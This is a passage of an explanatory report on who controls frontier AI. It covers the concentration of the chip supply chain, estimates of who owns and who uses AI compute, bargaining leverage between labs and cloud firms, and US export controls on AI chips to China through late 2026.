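# Who Controls Frontier AI: Computing Power, Model Access and the Leverage of Labs, Governments, Cloud Companies and Open-Weight Developers

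## What is scarce in frontier AI, and what gives one party power over another

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, usually called labs or frontier developers, train them: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and the AI divisions of Meta and SpaceX. Training uses an enormous number of arithmetic operations on text and other data to gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This takes specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them, which people in the field collectively call compute.

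Few companies make the chips, few own them in large numbers, and few hold the weights of the best models. Any of these companies can hold up others' work by refusing to deal with them, and can therefore ask for a higher price, a share of the business, or a say in what others do with a model.

### From the lithography machine to the user

The chain begins with lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that do this with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which is used for the finest circuits, according to cash.ch's *ASML mit Rekordumsatz und optimistischem Ausblick* (2026). ASML sold 17 of these machines in the third quarter of 2026 for $4.59 billion, about $270 million each, and expects demand for its lithography systems to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion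 quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

Chip factories buy the machines. TSMC of Taiwan, which manufactures chips designed by other companies, had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits beside the processor. South Korea's SK hynix has the largest share of the HBM market, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, according to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economist's survey of the whole supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers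 (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. The labs train their models on that compute and usually keep the finished models on servers that they or a cloud company run. Users send requests to those servers over the internet and receive answers.

Sources disagree about how large Nvidia's lead is. Akimitsu says one firm supplies 86% of AI accelerators, while Tom's Hardware, in *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), puts Nvidia's share at about 70% and expects it to shrink as Google, Amazon and others introduce their own chips. The difference hardly matters for chip fabrication, the previous step in the supply chain, because TSMC makes the custom chips as well as Nvidia's.

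To compare the steps, Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure antitrust agencies rely on, which is the sum of the squares of every holder's percentage share. A single holder gives 10,000, and four equal holders give 2,500. For ordinary computer memory (DRAM), The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) lists shares of 38, 29, 21 and 9% for the four largest makers, and the squares add up to 2,807. Akimitsu's figure for HBM, where three firms have the entire market, is 4,174. Packaging comes to 8,100 and EUV lithography to 10,000. Cloud services, at 1,410, and the use of frontier models, at about 1,150, are both below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated.

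Those two low figures are open to doubt. The cloud figure is based on revenue from all cloud services, of which AI chips are only a part. The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models, and about two thirds of its activity in July 2026 went to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A customer who needs the strongest model available does not have a dozen interchangeable suppliers. Market shares also depend heavily on how the market is defined. TSMC had 38% of the chip-making industry in 2025 on the broad count in Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, yet no other contract manufacturer has competitive volume in the most advanced processes, which AI chips use. Still, the general pattern in Akimitsu's numbers holds. Far fewer companies control the physical steps behind the chip than compete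 in the model market, which gets most of the public attention.

### Why compute can be controlled and weights are harder to hold

Sastry and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that four properties of compute make it a workable point of control.

Computing power is detectable because large training runs take tens of thousands of chips in buildings the size of several football fields, which need large power connections and permits. An owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody has yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. Even an observer who finds the building cannot tell what the chips are computing unless the operator keeps records and shares them.

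Compute is also excludable. To use a chip, one must have it or rent time on it, and whoever has it can keep others out, in the crudest case by disconnecting it from the network or cutting its power. Computing capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to others at that moment.

Computing power can be measured because chips are countable and have published speeds. A regulator can write a threshold into a rule and check a data centre against it, which nobody can do with a research team's talent.

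Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, and new companies are slow to enter it. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government that wants to influence the world's supply of AI chips therefore needs to deal with only a few companies.

Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
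|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but the contrast between the first and last columns is real. A model's weights are a file that takes months to produce on a huge cluster but costs almost nothing to copy, and the original holder still has it afterwards. Excludability is rated medium because a developer can keep the file on guarded servers. But if a thief takes it or the developer publishes it, as open-weight developers do on purpose, no one can recall the copies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) accordingly treats granting or withholding weights as an instrument of governance, alongside licences and norms.

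Anyone who copies the weights still needs chips to run them. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while serving many users takes thousands. A thief could therefore use the model without being able to offer it to millions of people. But a few dozen chips would be enough for a few dangerous uses, and controls on large clusters would not detect them.

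### What a training run takes

The unit that shows the scarcity best is the chip-day, one chip working for one day. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) a second at its peak. In a large cluster chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they reach 40% of the peak on average. One chip then manages

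10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day.

Now take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is five times the size at which the US government's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, obliged developers to report a model. The run needs

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.46 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 14.5 million chip-days.

The training run would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips and almost four years on 10,000, by which time the model would be out of date. If utilisation were 30%, lower than assumed here, the run on 100,000 chips would take about 193 days.

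A cluster of 100,000 H100s is hard to overlook because its servers alone draw nearly 130 megawatts, based on the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues give for a server with eight H100s. Networking, storage and cooling add to that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's entire capacity was roughly the size of such a cluster at the end of 2023, and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents two years later. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Performance on real workloads may be better or worse than these ratings suggest.

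AI labs need chips for experiments and for answering users, as well as for final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and that in 2025 about half of its total compute went to research and training and half to answering users. A lab that lost its chips would therefore lose its current income as well as the means to develop its next model.

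### Leverage

Scarcity alone does not settle who can dictate terms to whom. A supplier may have something rare and still depend on its one big customer. What counts is how much each side would lose if the other walked away:

leverage of A over B = value of the deal to B − value of B's best alternative.

In a hypothetical case, a lab rents 100,000 chips from a cloud company, Northern, and expects a profit of $6 billion from the contract. Without it, the lab could get older chips from several sellers and make $1 billion, so Northern's leverage over the lab is $5 billion. Northern earns $3 billion from the contract and could get $2 billion for the same chips from smaller customers, so the lab's leverage over Northern is $1 billion. If Northern asks for more rent, or for a veto over some uses of the model, the lab does better to accept any demand that costs it less than $5 billion than to lose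 the contract.

Then a second supplier, Southern, opens with similar chips. If the lab moved there, it would face some delay and make $5.5 billion. Northern's leverage over the lab falls from $5 billion to $0.5 billion. Southern also competes for the smaller customers, so if the lab left, Northern could now get only $1.5 billion for its chips. This raises the lab's leverage over Northern to $1.5 billion. The lab has the same chips and model as before, but it can now press Northern for concessions.

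All of this depends on Southern having chips to spare. If Southern is sold out for two years, the lab's alternative is still worth $1 billion. If Northern cuts the lab off halfway through a training run and Southern needs six months to make room, the alternative is worth much less than it was on the day the lab signed. Northern then has more leverage, whether or not the contract lets Northern use it.

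In the real supply chain, TSMC is close to Northern's position before Southern arrives. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's average price per wafer rose by about 15.9% a year from 2019 through 2025, and that it told customers to expect another 5 to 10% on its most advanced processes from January 2026. They pay because Samsung, the obvious alternative, was getting usable chips from only 30 to 40% of its output on a comparable process for much of 2025. In memory, by contrast, China's CXMT has grown into a fourth large maker of ordinary DRAM. Herald Business reports that Apple has lobbied the Trump administration for permission to buy from it. Apple can't use CXMT as an alternative if the government forbids it, so the government's decision also affects how much the existing suppliers can charge. According to the same report, SK hynix signed long-term agreements early in the upswing and could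 not take full advantage when memory prices jumped, because its terms reflected the leverage it had when it signed.

Some suppliers have leverage that the price of their product barely reflects. Akimitsu explains why with a standard result from production theory. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Gallium, a metal that chipmaking needs, is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise would have little effect. Losing the supply would do far more harm. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It put exports under licence in 2023 and banned them to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu also finds that this dominance comes from refining capacity and has little to do with geology. Other countries could therefore build their own capacity, and a supplier that uses its leverage gives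 its customers a reason to do so.

### Owning, using and cutting off

People tend to conflate three powers when they talk about who "has" compute. The first is owning the chips, which brings the income from renting them out and the right to choose who rents them next. The second is using the chips for one's own training runs and products. The third is being able to stop someone else from using them.

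Epoch AI counts rented chips as the property of the cloud company. On that basis, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Most of it belongs to companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Google owns far more compute than its own lab uses, because it also rents chips to outsiders and uses them for search and advertising. Ownership can also be hard to assign, because outside investors may own part of a data centre, or lenders may hold it as collateral, while the company whose name is on it operates it.

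Who owns or uses the chips is a poor guide to who can cut off access. A cloud company can disconnect a customer within minutes, if its contract and the law allow it. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia can restrict future supply by refusing further sales, but a lab that already has a large fleet of chips could go on training and serving users for a long time before it felt the full effect. A government may own almost no AI chips and still forbid a sale or order a service to stop. The developer of a closed model can shut out a user within an hour, even if it runs the model on rented chips, including a company that has built its own product on the model.

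## Who owns the chips and who uses them

No company or government publishes a register of AI chips, so any statement about who owns them is an estimate. The most detailed free estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. It estimates that the five hyperscalers together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million H100s. Epoch AI attributes almost 4 million of those to TPUs, which Google designs itself. Without them, Google would rank well behind Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

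### From sales to shares

Nvidia and its competitors report revenue but seldom the number of chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue and the average prices that analysts and the press report. It then divides the world total among owners. Through 2025 Google and Amazon rented out their own chips but did not sell them, so Epoch counts the two companies as the owners of all those chips. It assigns Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group.

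Nvidia's chips make up most of the total, but Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys. It does tell investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses outside analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of that revenue, and Microsoft presumably buys little else from Nvidia, so its share of data-centre sales is 0.19 ÷ 0.88, or a little over 21%.

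A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers pay 5 to 10% less. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at one half and d at 10%, this is 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.06. With a 5% discount it is about 1.03. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

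Epoch AI checks its estimates against companies' capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was building rapidly for AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. This adjustment is a judgement, and the model contains several others, such as relying on one research firm's count for Oracle's 2024 share.

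To show the uncertainty in its estimates, Epoch AI runs its model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, then reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. For Google's TPUs, that range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If all other estimates stayed the same, Google's share of the world total could be from about 21% to 27%. The true number can still fall outside such a range if an assumption is wrong. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after it replaced an inference from one group of data centres with Amazon's own disclosures.

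A counting error also explains why older texts give the five hyperscalers a smaller share of the world's compute. Epoch AI earlier put their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which added about a million H100-equivalents to the world total, as it reported when it corrected the data in April 2026. The five companies' 14.25 million are 68% of the 21 million total with the double counting and 71% of the 20 million without it, so the correction accounts for nearly all of the difference. The world total has also grown with later sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the January 2026 figure, which probably covered sales only through September 2025. Epoch AI now puts sales through that date at about 16 million, and sales through December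 2025 at about 20 million.

The choice of unit also matters, because H100-equivalents ignore fast memory, which AI agents need a lot of for long tasks. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Li found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied half of the peak arithmetic in mid-2026 but about 73% of the capacity for agents, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's report on the analysis, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By this measure, a company with many Blackwells owns more of the world's compute than its H100-equivalents suggest. However, the agent figures come from a model of the hardware, and one Blackwell chip produced only about half the predicted output in a test with the open-weight model Kimi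 K3.

### Large users that own little

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a second set of estimates, for the compute that five American labs use for research, training and answering users. The table sets these beside the ownership figures. The figures for the five hyperscalers come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which took them from Epoch AI's data. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with 90% ranges in brackets.

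| Company | Owned | Share of world total | Used by the company's own lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | no estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | no estimate |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% | no estimate |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | no estimate |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 3% | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |
| OpenAI | very little | | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
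| Anthropic | very little | | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |

OpenAI probably used slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, but the ranges overlap enough that the order could be reversed. Google owns three times as much compute as DeepMind uses, and says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the institute divided that power among the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

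The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it comes from a memo in which OpenAI, which had an interest in how its competitor looked, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, and 42% of OpenAI's compute would be about 0.73 million H100-equivalents, below the bottom of the range. But spending could understate Anthropic's compute if it added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon had about 470,000 H100-equivalents running at one Indiana campus, which it reportedly built for Anthropic, and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere. A total near a million therefore seems reasonable.

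The distinction between owning and using chips is also less clear when a cloud company hosts a lab's model. When Microsoft sells access to an OpenAI model on its own cloud, Microsoft controls the chips and OpenAI cannot move them to research. The OpenAI figure probably leaves out this compute, which could raise it by up to 25%. Anthropic's figure includes the chips its cloud partners use to run Claude for their customers, because Anthropic pays for them.

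Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that this was probably less than half of the world's AI compute. Their share depends on how long chips take to start running after they are sold. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five labs used 38% of them. If it is six months, 12 million were running and the labs used 51%. The remaining chips select posts and advertisements, generate images and video, run biology models, and serve smaller developers and users of open-weight models.

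The obvious reason OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips is that buying them would take far more money at once. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its revenue was $4.5 billion, so it already relied on investors to pay the rent. Servers with Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, cost a little under $50,000 per chip, and each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. At that price, a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would have cost up to $34 billion, excluding buildings. OpenAI's compute needs also roughly quadrupled each year. The hyperscalers could pay for such growth with profits from older businesses, and they already had sites with power. Akimitsu finds that a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, and that access to electricity increasingly determines who can build a data centre.

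Even companies that own many chips also rent them. Meta has signed contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and passes them on to its own customers. Labs may also come to own more chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUv7 chips from Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply them. Broadcom speaks of one gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic in 2026, which would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025. However, the ownership arrangements for the data centre that seems to go with the order are complicated.

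### How concentrated is ownership?

Akimitsu's index for the cloud market, 1,410, is based on revenue. With the ownership shares in the table, one can calculate an index for the chips themselves. The five hyperscalers contribute

25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5² ≈ 1,240.

The other owners hold the remaining 28.75%. If that is split into many tiny holdings, it adds almost nothing to the total, so the lower bound is 1,240. If a single company holds all of it, it adds 28.75², or about 830, for an upper bound of 2,070. The US agencies' threshold for high concentration is 1,800, which lies between the two, so these bounds alone can't show whether chip ownership is highly concentrated.

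The remainder includes CoreWeave, with about 4.3% of the world total, and SpaceX, with about 2.8%, which together raise the lower bound to 1,265. It also includes Chinese companies, which together have about 5%. Even if they counted as a single owner and the last 16.7% belonged to one imaginary company larger than Amazon, the index would only reach 1,570. Epoch AI describes this last group as dozens of small cloud companies, along with state-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips, so the true value is probably close to 1,300. That is near Akimitsu's cloud figure and below the agencies' line. Moving Google's TPU count from one end of its range to the other changes the index by about 170 points.

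Model development is even less concentrated. Akimitsu gives an index of about 490 for 2025, based on how many frontier models each developer released. Sorting the same models by the developer's nationality gives an index of about 2,977 for 2023 and 5,539 for 2026. Grouping companies by country raises the index because their shares are added together before being squared. Ten companies with 5% each contribute 250 to an index by company, but 2,500 to an index by country if all ten come from the same one.

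The 2026 value covers only the 23 models released through July, so each model adds more than four percentage points to its country's share, and Akimitsu marks the value as provisional. The last full year, 2025, is a better guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, which gives a value of about 4,040 for the two countries. The value has risen since 2023 even if the 2026 figure turns out to be too high.

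Chip ownership can be sorted by nationality in the same way. The American companies in the table hold about 78% of the world's chips, and 78² is roughly 6,100.

| | Index by company | Index by country |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025 | about 490 | about 4,040 |
| AI chips owned at the end of 2025 | 1,265 to 1,570 | at least 6,100 |

Both rows are far more concentrated by country than by company, but the countries' positions differ. China released slightly more frontier models than the United States, while American companies owned about 15 times as many chips as Chinese companies owned through official channels. The release count weights small and large models equally, which favors countries that release many small ones. The chip count leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

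### Do the US and China control 90%?

GZERO Media writes, without giving a source, that American and Chinese technology together account for 90% of global computing power. The article also cites an Oxford University count of AI computing hubs, in which American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. The American and Chinese hubs make up 95% of that total, so the 90% does not follow from this count, which also gives small and huge hubs the same weight. The figure may come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which breaks down the performance of the world's AI supercomputers by the country where they are located, but no published link connects the two. The paper adds that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many serve customers over the cloud.

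The ownership data provide an independent check. American companies own 78% and Chinese companies 5%, for a total of 83%. Epoch AI estimates that another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. These are 1.5 to 8% of the world total and bring the sum to between 85 and 91%. Smaller American owners such as Tesla add a little more, so a rough total of 90% is plausible.

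On these numbers, American companies own at least six times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even with the highest estimate of smuggling, so it is misleading to treat the two as comparable holders. American companies also put many of their data centres in other countries, so a count by location would give different figures. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres, finished or under construction, are in China.

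### What market shares leave out

Economists who study competition have long warned against inferring market power directly from concentration. Akimitsu cites Shapiro's point that a company can also become large by being efficient. Leverage is even harder to infer from market shares, because it depends on what two particular companies would each lose if they stopped doing business together.

Amazon owns an eighth of the world's AI compute. Its Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by electrical power. If so, Epoch AI calculates, Anthropic, by far the largest outside customer for these chips, was using about 58% of all those Amazon had deployed. If the two companies stopped working together, Anthropic would have to replace about half of its computing capacity at short notice, and Amazon would have to find new customers for most of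 its Trainium2 chips. Their contracts determine how much leverage this dependence gives each company.

Nvidia invests in CoreWeave's smaller competitors and other new cloud companies. Epoch AI interprets this as an effort to keep a few hyperscalers from dominating demand for Nvidia's chips.

Ownership shares also do not distinguish chips that a new customer could rent from chips that are already taken. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent labs, are using more chips every year. In a hypothetical from Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. A cloud company would then have few other customers of that size, and a lab would find few large blocks of chips that its competitor had not already rented.

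Spare capacity has made SpaceX an important supplier, though it holds only about 3% of the world's AI chips. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay SpaceX, which develops competing models, up to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's total cloud bill for 2025.

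## Government control over chips and rented computing

The United States has controlled exports of AI chips since October 2022, chiefly to keep the most powerful ones from Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, writes the rules and has revised them nearly every year. For most of that time, BIS restricted sales, while Chinese companies rented the same chips in data centres abroad. BIS moved to restrict renting in November 2026.

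### How a chip control works

A chip control begins with a performance threshold. BIS gives every chip a rating called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers the chip works on.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same rating. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the H200, a later chip with more memory, at the same rating as the H100, and the newer B200 at about 36,000. The main category of controlled data-centre chips starts at 4,800. Since 2023 BIS has also considered performance density, the rating divided by the area of the chip, so that a maker cannot avoid the threshold by selling several small chips instead of one large one.

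Shipping a controlled chip to a restricted destination requires a licence, and the policy for reviewing applications matters as much as the threshold for controlling a chip. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application and can attach conditions. BIS can open or close a market by switching between these policies, without changing the list of controlled chips.

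TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a rule that applied only within the United States would achieve little. The foreign direct product rule extends US regulations to chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, which almost every advanced chip factory needs. The control also covers products that contain the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a foreign manufacturer builds a controlled chip into a server, a dealer in a third country needs US government permission to sell that server to a Chinese buyer. Foreign companies comply because the United States can fine them or cut them off from American technology. In June 2026 BIS announced a $36 million penalty for the German manufacturer Bosch over shipments to Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips.

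Finally, the exporter has to check the end user. The restrictions apply to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. They also cover Macau, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under US arms embargoes. An exporter is liable if it has "knowledge" of a forbidden buyer or use. That includes being aware of a high probability of one, so not asking does not protect the exporter.

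### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The first rules covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The chip limits applied only to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia kept the arithmetic, slowed the connections and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023 BIS replaced connection speed with performance density in the test. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a rating of only about 2,400 but fast memory, making it poor for training models but good for answering users.

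A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can still design its own and have a foreign factory make them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for contract chipmakers and packaging firms. These firms must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise or BIS recognises the designer.

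In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence for advanced chips everywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), eighteen allies could buy freely, most other countries would get licences up to a national cap, and China and other embargoed countries would get almost none. A small buyer could order about 1,700 advanced chips (26.9 million TPP) a year without a licence. American cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

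Chip companies and allied governments protested the diffusion rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reported. The older controls on China stayed in place. BIS did not formally repeal the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, until November 2026. By then the government had used export controls against finished models, in a June 2026 order that took two offline.

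US policy on chip sales to China moved toward charging for export licences. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence even for Nvidia's H20 chip. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return for licences. The payment was of doubtful legality because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also brought in little, as Nvidia put H20 sales at about $50 million on its third-quarter earnings call in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

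In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, whose rating is almost seven times the H20's. The government now takes its share through a 25% import duty, which customs collects when TSMC ships the chips to the United States for inspection before they go on to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists further conditions. Exports may not reduce the supply to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers buy for domestic use. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and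 the Chinese buyers must screen their own users. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

### Licences and deliveries

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which reportedly worried that chips routed through US territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities. In July a US official told Congress that H200 exports were "minimal".

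Sales then picked up. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and the H200. It did not say how much came from the H200. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s and that another 600,000 were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, so that quarter's sales probably exclude most of the chips in Hong Kong.

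The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about 60% to the computing power that Chinese companies owned through official channels at the end of 2025. That total was about 1 million H100-equivalents, and an H200 has the same rating as an H100.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries before then. Six days after Kress spoke, Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of selling to China, returned as chief executive with Trump's help, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause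 on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

| Chip | TPP | US terms for Chinese buyers, late 2026 | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | Licence for approved buyers | About $50 million reported in late 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case licence, US testing, 25% duty, volume cap | Part of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, then a halt |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Barred | None legally |

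CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested Blackwell sales to China might follow in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced. Even if the US licenses a shipment, Beijing can stop it at its own border, as it did through most of 2026.

### Renting what one may not buy

While China could not import the best chips, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers, according to National Law Review. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, and some of the chips were probably smuggled into China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the diffusion rule came out, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly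 what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

BIS had told companies in published advice that its rules did not cover renting out computing time, because a cloud company that does so ships no product, software or technology to the user and therefore exports nothing. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), the industry had operated on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

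In January 2024, before it tried to restrict cloud customers, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks must. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. The reporting duty rested on Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025, while the identity checks rested on an order from his first term.

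Members of Congress have put forward bills with different targets:

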